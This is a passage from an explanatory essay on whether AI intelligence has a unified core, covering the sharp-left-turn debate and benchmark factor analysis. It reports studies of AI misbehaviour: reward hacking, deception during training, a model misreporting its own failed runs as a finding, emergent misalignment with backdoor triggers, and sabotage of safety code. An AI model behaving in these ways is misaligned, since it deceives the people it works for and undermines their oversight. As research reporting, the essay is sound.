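Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky, also believes in a kind of simple core. He thinks powerful minds come from simple learning processes applied to complicated data, and cites Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* in support. In his view, vision and language models differ mainly in their training data. But he is optimistic, because developers choose the data, which can supply values as well as abilities.

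Pope and Byrnes agree that a simple learning rule can produce a general mind. They disagree about whether people have already found a good enough rule and about what goals the resulting mind would learn. A simple learning rule gives little support to Ruthenis's argument, which requires the trained network itself to contain a compact mechanism, because gradient descent could just as well fill a network with millions of special cases.

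Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, questioned the need for a single general agent in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, that together could do everything a general agent does. Some of these services would develop new ones. Ruthenis would answer that a system without general intelligence cannot make real intellectual progress, and that adding general intelligence also brings goal-directed behaviour. So far companies have built single models that do many jobs, which is less modular than Drexler expected, though people mostly use these models as services for particular tasks.

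### Would it arrive abruptly?

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that an AI able to transform the world would come after slightly worse ones that had already changed it a lot. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He explained the large gap between chimpanzees and humans by arguing that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change in what it favoured could release a lot of unused potential. AI developers select for useful abilities all along, which should leave much less potential to release at once.

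Soares responds that the one known case of general intelligence did produce a sharp break. Humans suddenly outperformed other animals on measures such as flying speed, altitude and cargo capacity, although natural selection had worked continuously. This is evidence that such breaks can happen, but it comes from a single case and from a process that could not plan ahead or choose to pursue technology.

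In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result modestly favours Yudkowsky, who gave it about twice the probability. But AlphaProof had helped DeepMind reach a silver-medal score the year before, so this looks more like fast progress than a sudden jump.

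Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He replies that simple ideas can take a surprisingly long time to find, as wheels on suitcases did, and that mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. He also challenges believers in gradual progress to name an obstacle that would let the new approach do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence for years, and he cannot think of one himself.

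His best analogy is AlphaZero, which started from random play and then passed the best humans with little extra effort. Language models reached human level in many subjects by copying people, so their success is weak evidence of how hard it would be to go much further.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that a simple core could still take a long time to develop. Backpropagation supports this, since it is a short algorithm that took 26 years to succeed at image recognition. Byrnes could reply that researchers were waiting for faster computers, which a new algorithm would already have. That reply is fair only if his guess about one gaming GPU is roughly right, and the guess depends heavily on contested estimates of what the brain computes.

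In July 2026 Byrnes added a note about the many small improvements that have made language models more efficient. He thinks the usual account of them is somewhat misleading, and that it is true only to the extent that language models depend on data and computation in a way his kind of AI would not. He evidently still holds the theory. His forecast that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines and programming software, looks much worse after the proofs of 2026.

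### Would good values fail to carry over?

Pope mainly objects to Soares's comparison of AI training with evolution. Soares points out that natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception. Pope instead compares the genome to an AI's training code and the brain's connections to the network's weights. Evolution could edit only the genome, and it could not reward people for wanting to spread their genes, because ancestral humans had no concept of genes. Gradient descent changes the weights directly, in networks trained on a great deal of text about what people value.

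This objection is strong because a modern person is a new learner who grew up in the modern environment, not an ancestral human placed in it. People like ice cream because eating it triggers the reward for sugar and fat that evolution gave them. Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this is not easy. DeepSeek, for example, found that its models learned to exploit the models judging them.

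Byrnes accepts that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training but thinks Pope leaves out part of how people learn. Pope had attributed humanity's leap to our ability to pass on large quantities of ideas. Language models can already do this, so he saw no reason to expect another leap. Byrnes adds the abilities to judge which ideas make sense and to keep building on the good ones. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more. An AI that could do this in every field would discover options that nobody had considered during its training, as people discovered contraception, and its old values might not cover them.

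Proof checkers can check work in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for business or moral philosophy, so success at formal proofs does not show that AI has the general ability Byrnes has in mind. Millidge has argued that values could instead carry over further than abilities, because recognising a good result is usually easier than producing one.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes grants that today's language models generally seem nice and thinks the niceness is mostly real. He attributes it to pretraining, which turns observations of people directly into behaviour. He illustrates how much pretraining contributes with an invented example of a model solving a hard mathematical problem.

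| Stage | Chance of a correct answer | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10<sup>−50</sup> | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% | 3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 5 |

Each bit doubles the chance. Pretraining supplies about 95 per cent of the bits here, somewhat less than the 99 per cent Byrnes attributes to it. The figures are guesses, but they illustrate the argument that if abilities come mostly from imitating people, human habits such as kindness come with them.

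The AI that Byrnes expects would never copy people in this way. It would learn about kindness as a fact about humans, much as someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream without feeling any urge to join. Somebody would have to write a reward function that makes such a system care about people, and nobody knows how. Byrnes is working on the problem and is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

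His argument is a good reason to doubt that good behaviour in language models would transfer to a very different kind of AI. But Soares needs a good reason to expect that a language model that stays close to its pretraining would suddenly lose its values, and the argument doesn't provide one.

### Can weaker systems provide evidence?

Ruthenis explains most clearly why experiments on current models might mislead researchers. If a general core has formed but controls only a tiny part of what a model does, a safety method that ignores the core would look effective, and one aimed at the core would look like wasted effort. Researchers would then perfect the wrong methods and discover their mistake only when the core came to control the model.

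Detecting a core from outside would also be hard. A language model can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2 if it is told that "vulpnftj", a made-up variable, equals −1. Ruthenis thinks it does this by filling in blanks in a routine it already has, and that it has more abstract routines for whole subjects such as mathematics or philosophy. A large enough collection of these routines would look like general intelligence to anyone who saw only the answers.

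If good behaviour is no evidence of safety and broad ability is no evidence of a core, observations of current models can hardly count against the argument, which is a problem for the theory as well as for its critics. Soares acknowledges this and calls it inconvenient. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that systems passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might too, though he could not specify the levels in advance.

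The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page lists several replies. In one from 2022, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued that researchers might see such a turn coming. An ability can seem to appear suddenly when a test counts only complete solutions, even though accuracy on each step has risen steadily. Finer measurements would then give warning. They would help less if the model's goals changed without affecting its answers, so researchers would also need to examine its internal workings.

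### Risk arguments that do without a core

If intelligence has a unified core, the main effect on the pessimistic case is that danger would arrive more suddenly. AI could still become dangerous without such a core, but people would probably have more chances to notice and respond.

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) starts from ordinary features of training. Developers reward the wrong things by mistake. A system that understands its situation may then behave well to get through training, and the goals it has learned may cause harm in new circumstances. Ngo divides this process into phases but expects no sharp boundaries between them. Each step could happen in a network made entirely of special cases, as long as some of them involve planning.

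Byrnes describes another risk for ordinary language models. Suppose 36 per cent of a pretrained model's tendencies are reliably nice, 4 per cent are nice only until betrayal is advantageous, and the rest are rude or incoherent. Training on people's ratings removes most of the rest, but raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so the ratio stays at nine to one. Reinforcement learning for success on difficult tasks could then shift the ratio towards the second kind, since cheating sometimes works. The more such training developers use, the less the model's original imitation of people protects them.

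In Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, companies and governments gradually hand decisions to systems that are good at improving whatever people can measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profits. The measurements keep getting better while the things people care about get worse, and eventually the systems are too complicated and too useful to replace. This scenario does not require an AI that plans to deceive anyone.

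## Whether current models behave as if they had one core ability

If a capable mind runs on a unified core, improving the core should improve nearly everything the mind does, so scores on very different tests should rise together. They do among language models, even more than among people. This is consistent with the first premise of the core argument, that a compact, general mechanism exists, but other causes can produce the same pattern.

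### Extracting a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain it. Researchers now apply the same idea to AI models by treating each model as a test-taker. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes factor analysis, which separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. Principal component analysis, a simpler related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is called the first component, and its share of the total variance indicates how strong the general factor is.

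The share is easy to calculate if there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation, r.

1. Rescale each test so that its variance is 1. The total variance is then k.
2. Give every test the same weight, 1/√k, so that the squared weights add up to 1.
3. The variance of the weighted sum is 1 + (k − 1)r. Each test contributes its own variance, and each pair adds a contribution from its correlation.
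4. Divide by the total. The first component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance.

With four tests, a share of 92 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, and a share of 64 per cent to about 0.52. Four unrelated tests would still give a share of 25 per cent in a very large sample. With a few dozen tests, that minimum is close to zero and the share is close to the correlation. Percentages from small and large sets of tests are therefore not directly comparable.

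Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variance across 12 benchmarks and 591 models. They thought this factor was better described as achievement than as intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In human test-takers, the first component usually explains 40 to 60 per cent.

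### Did the general factor shrink?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so one of his main analyses used the 22 models with results on four tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs).

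| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period includes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 every company followed the same recipe, so models differed mainly in how far they had taken it. Companies then began to specialise, and models began to hand work to tools. He compares the result to Minsky's society of mind.

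The fall to 64 per cent is very weak evidence because it depends on four models. With so few, scores line up by chance, and the first component would average roughly 60 per cent even if the four tests were unrelated. Krakauer himself calls the two-factor pattern in this period suggestive and says the data cannot confirm it.

He has better evidence from five tests, the original four plus the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. On these, the first component's share fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third, with seven models in each. This fall came before the reasoning models, so they cannot have caused it. When he pooled models from all periods, the first component's share on the original four tests stayed above 90 per cent throughout.

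The models could also have become more alike in general ability without becoming more specialised. Suppose general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each test adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two tests then correlate at 100/109, or 0.92. If the standard deviation of general ability halves to 5 points and nothing else changes, the correlation drops to 25/34, or 0.74. With four tests, the first component's share of the variance falls from 94 to 80 per cent, about as much as it fell between the second and third periods in Krakauer's table. Something like this is plausible, since the average score on the five tests rose from 59 to 80 per cent, and tests barely distinguish between good models when scores are near the maximum.

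Krakauer also removed the general factor and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interpreted as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But an average of about −0.25 is unavoidable when the five tests have nearly equal weights, because what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. The two hardest tests, MATH and GPQA Diamond, were still positively correlated after the removal, as were arithmetic and programming. These correlations are more informative than the average and suggest some narrower abilities beneath the general factor.

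Models' scores on the factor are modest evidence against an abrupt arrival of the core so far. On a scale from 0 for the weakest model with complete results to 100 for the strongest, GPT-3.5 scored 14, GPT-4 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was large, but later steps were smaller, and none brought the sudden change in behaviour that Soares predicts. The scores cannot rule out a later abrupt arrival, because models already come close to the maximum on several of these tests.

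### General capability and "Claudiness"

The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for further dimensions in the same data and found that the first component explained about half the variance. For a few dozen tests, that corresponds to an average correlation between tests of about 0.5. This is close to the figure behind Krakauer's 64 per cent, but Epoch AI's data showed no sign that a general factor had collapsed.

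A model scored high on the second component if it was good at office tasks and operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. Five of Anthropic's Claude models had the highest scores and GPT-5 had the lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was only just larger than expected from random data. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores using similar models, which might have made the pattern look tidier than it is.

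Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

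One could test this with an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If scores on it still followed the general dimension, the deep explanation would gain support. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual.

### Why a general factor does not prove a single mechanism

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose models differ in 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 520 of them. Any two tests then share about 270 abilities, and their scores correlate at 270/520, or 0.52. The first component of four such tests would explain 64 per cent of the variance in scores. If each test drew on 890 of the abilities, the first component would explain 92 per cent, even though no single core ability produced the scores.

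Thomson's account fits language models well. Answering a chemistry exam question takes reading, recall, some arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions, and a programming exercise takes much the same abilities.

Scores can also rise together when tests have no abilities in common. A model trained on twice as much text will usually learn more French grammar and more chemistry, even if separate parts of the network handle them. In the 2023 study of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Correlations also depend on the period covered because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within categories. This does not establish that the categories share a mechanism.

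Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting each test's average improvement per year. The share of variance explained by the first component on five tests fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so a general factor remained. But a release date is a poor measure of the data and computation used to train a model, because companies often release large and small models at about the same time. A better check would compare models of similar size trained with similar amounts of data and computation. The near-linear relation between compression and test scores is ambiguous in the same way.

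A general factor therefore only slightly supports the premise that a compact core exists, although its absence would have seriously weakened that premise.

### Uneven profiles in late 2026

Models with nearly equal overall scores can have quite different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra ranks ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall on Epoch AI's index but behind it in software.

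| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

These gaps are small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1's overall score was 166 by 23 October, so an ordinary revision of the index can be as large as the gap between two leading models.

Epoch AI found clearer weaknesses when it tested models on its own staff's work. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Reviewers graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring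 judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. Tasks from a single organisation are a narrow sample, and some of the shortfall may reflect what this particular employer values. Still, the highest scores for general ability did not mean that a model could do this work unaided.

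Other testers found OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra uneven. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested it on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). They ranked the model first overall but considered it bad at software engineering. Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that the model scored 5 points higher overall than its predecessor and led in robotics, but did not improve on Artificial Analysis' coding index.

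GPT-6.2 Astra also tends to guess instead of responding that it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis measured how often each model guessed on the factual questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless gave more correct answers on this test than any model except Fable 5.2. A model can evidently know a lot and still be poor at recognising or admitting what it does not know. This weakness barely affects an overall score. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives avoiding guesses a weight of 5 per cent in the version of its index introduced in October, so a guessing rate of 59 per cent lowers a model's score by less than three points out of 100.

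Today's models improve broadly, but a gain in one field does not reliably bring an equal gain in another. A strong core is supposed to carry ability into new domains, so this weakens the idea that current models already run on a single one. It doesn't weaken the prediction that a later system will, since Ruthenis expects a core to have little influence at first.

### Do dispositions spread as well?

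Whether a model guesses depends partly on how it tends to behave, not only on what it can do. The core argument's fourth premise is that good values do not spread along with ability. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that bad behaviour, at least, can spread surprisingly far.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were clearly harmful or hostile. These included statements that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice about medicines for a bored user. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent. The original model gave almost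 no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and training on the same code produced almost no misalignment. The model seems to have learned less from the code than from what writing it implied about the assistant. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. This version was misaligned on subjects other than code only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found little wrong.

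Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned, and nearly all were still coherent. They also found a direction linked to the misbehaviour in one model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Removing that direction from models trained on other kinds of bad advice eliminated most of their misalignment too.

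When researchers interfered with one internal feature, many kinds of bad behaviour declined together. This supports the existence of a compact mechanism inside the network, but one closer to a shared character than to a general problem-solver. Evidence of this kind is missing for general ability, so the result adds little to the first premise.

Work published in 2026 made the effect look less like an accident. The version of the original study in *Nature* in January reported that GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training a model on bad medical advice also makes it behave badly on other subjects. They could confine the bad behaviour to medicine only by adding a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere. Becoming bad in general fitted the training examples with a smaller change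 to the weights. Gradient descent therefore tends to find the broad change first, much as Gwern expected it to find a generic method when that is easier to learn than many special ones.

For the fourth premise, the evidence points both ways. Soares's argument requires training in good behaviour to stay shallow while ability spreads. Emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of narrow training can change behaviour almost everywhere, and OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good answers could largely reverse the change. This is encouraging because good behaviour may spread by the same route. But the original narrow training gave the models a worse character while they could still write fluent, coherent answers, so their ability did not keep their values from changing. Nobody had chosen the broad change either. Byrnes could add that the broad change depends on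 ideas of good and bad characters that a model learns in pretraining, and that the AI he expects would not be pretrained in the same way.

The effect can also arise without deliberately harmful examples. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with imaginary attackers and sabotage code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

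Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations again, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. This supports part of the fifth premise, that safe behaviour in one kind of system can be poor evidence about another. In this case the gap was between two uses of the same model, and it arose without a newly formed core.
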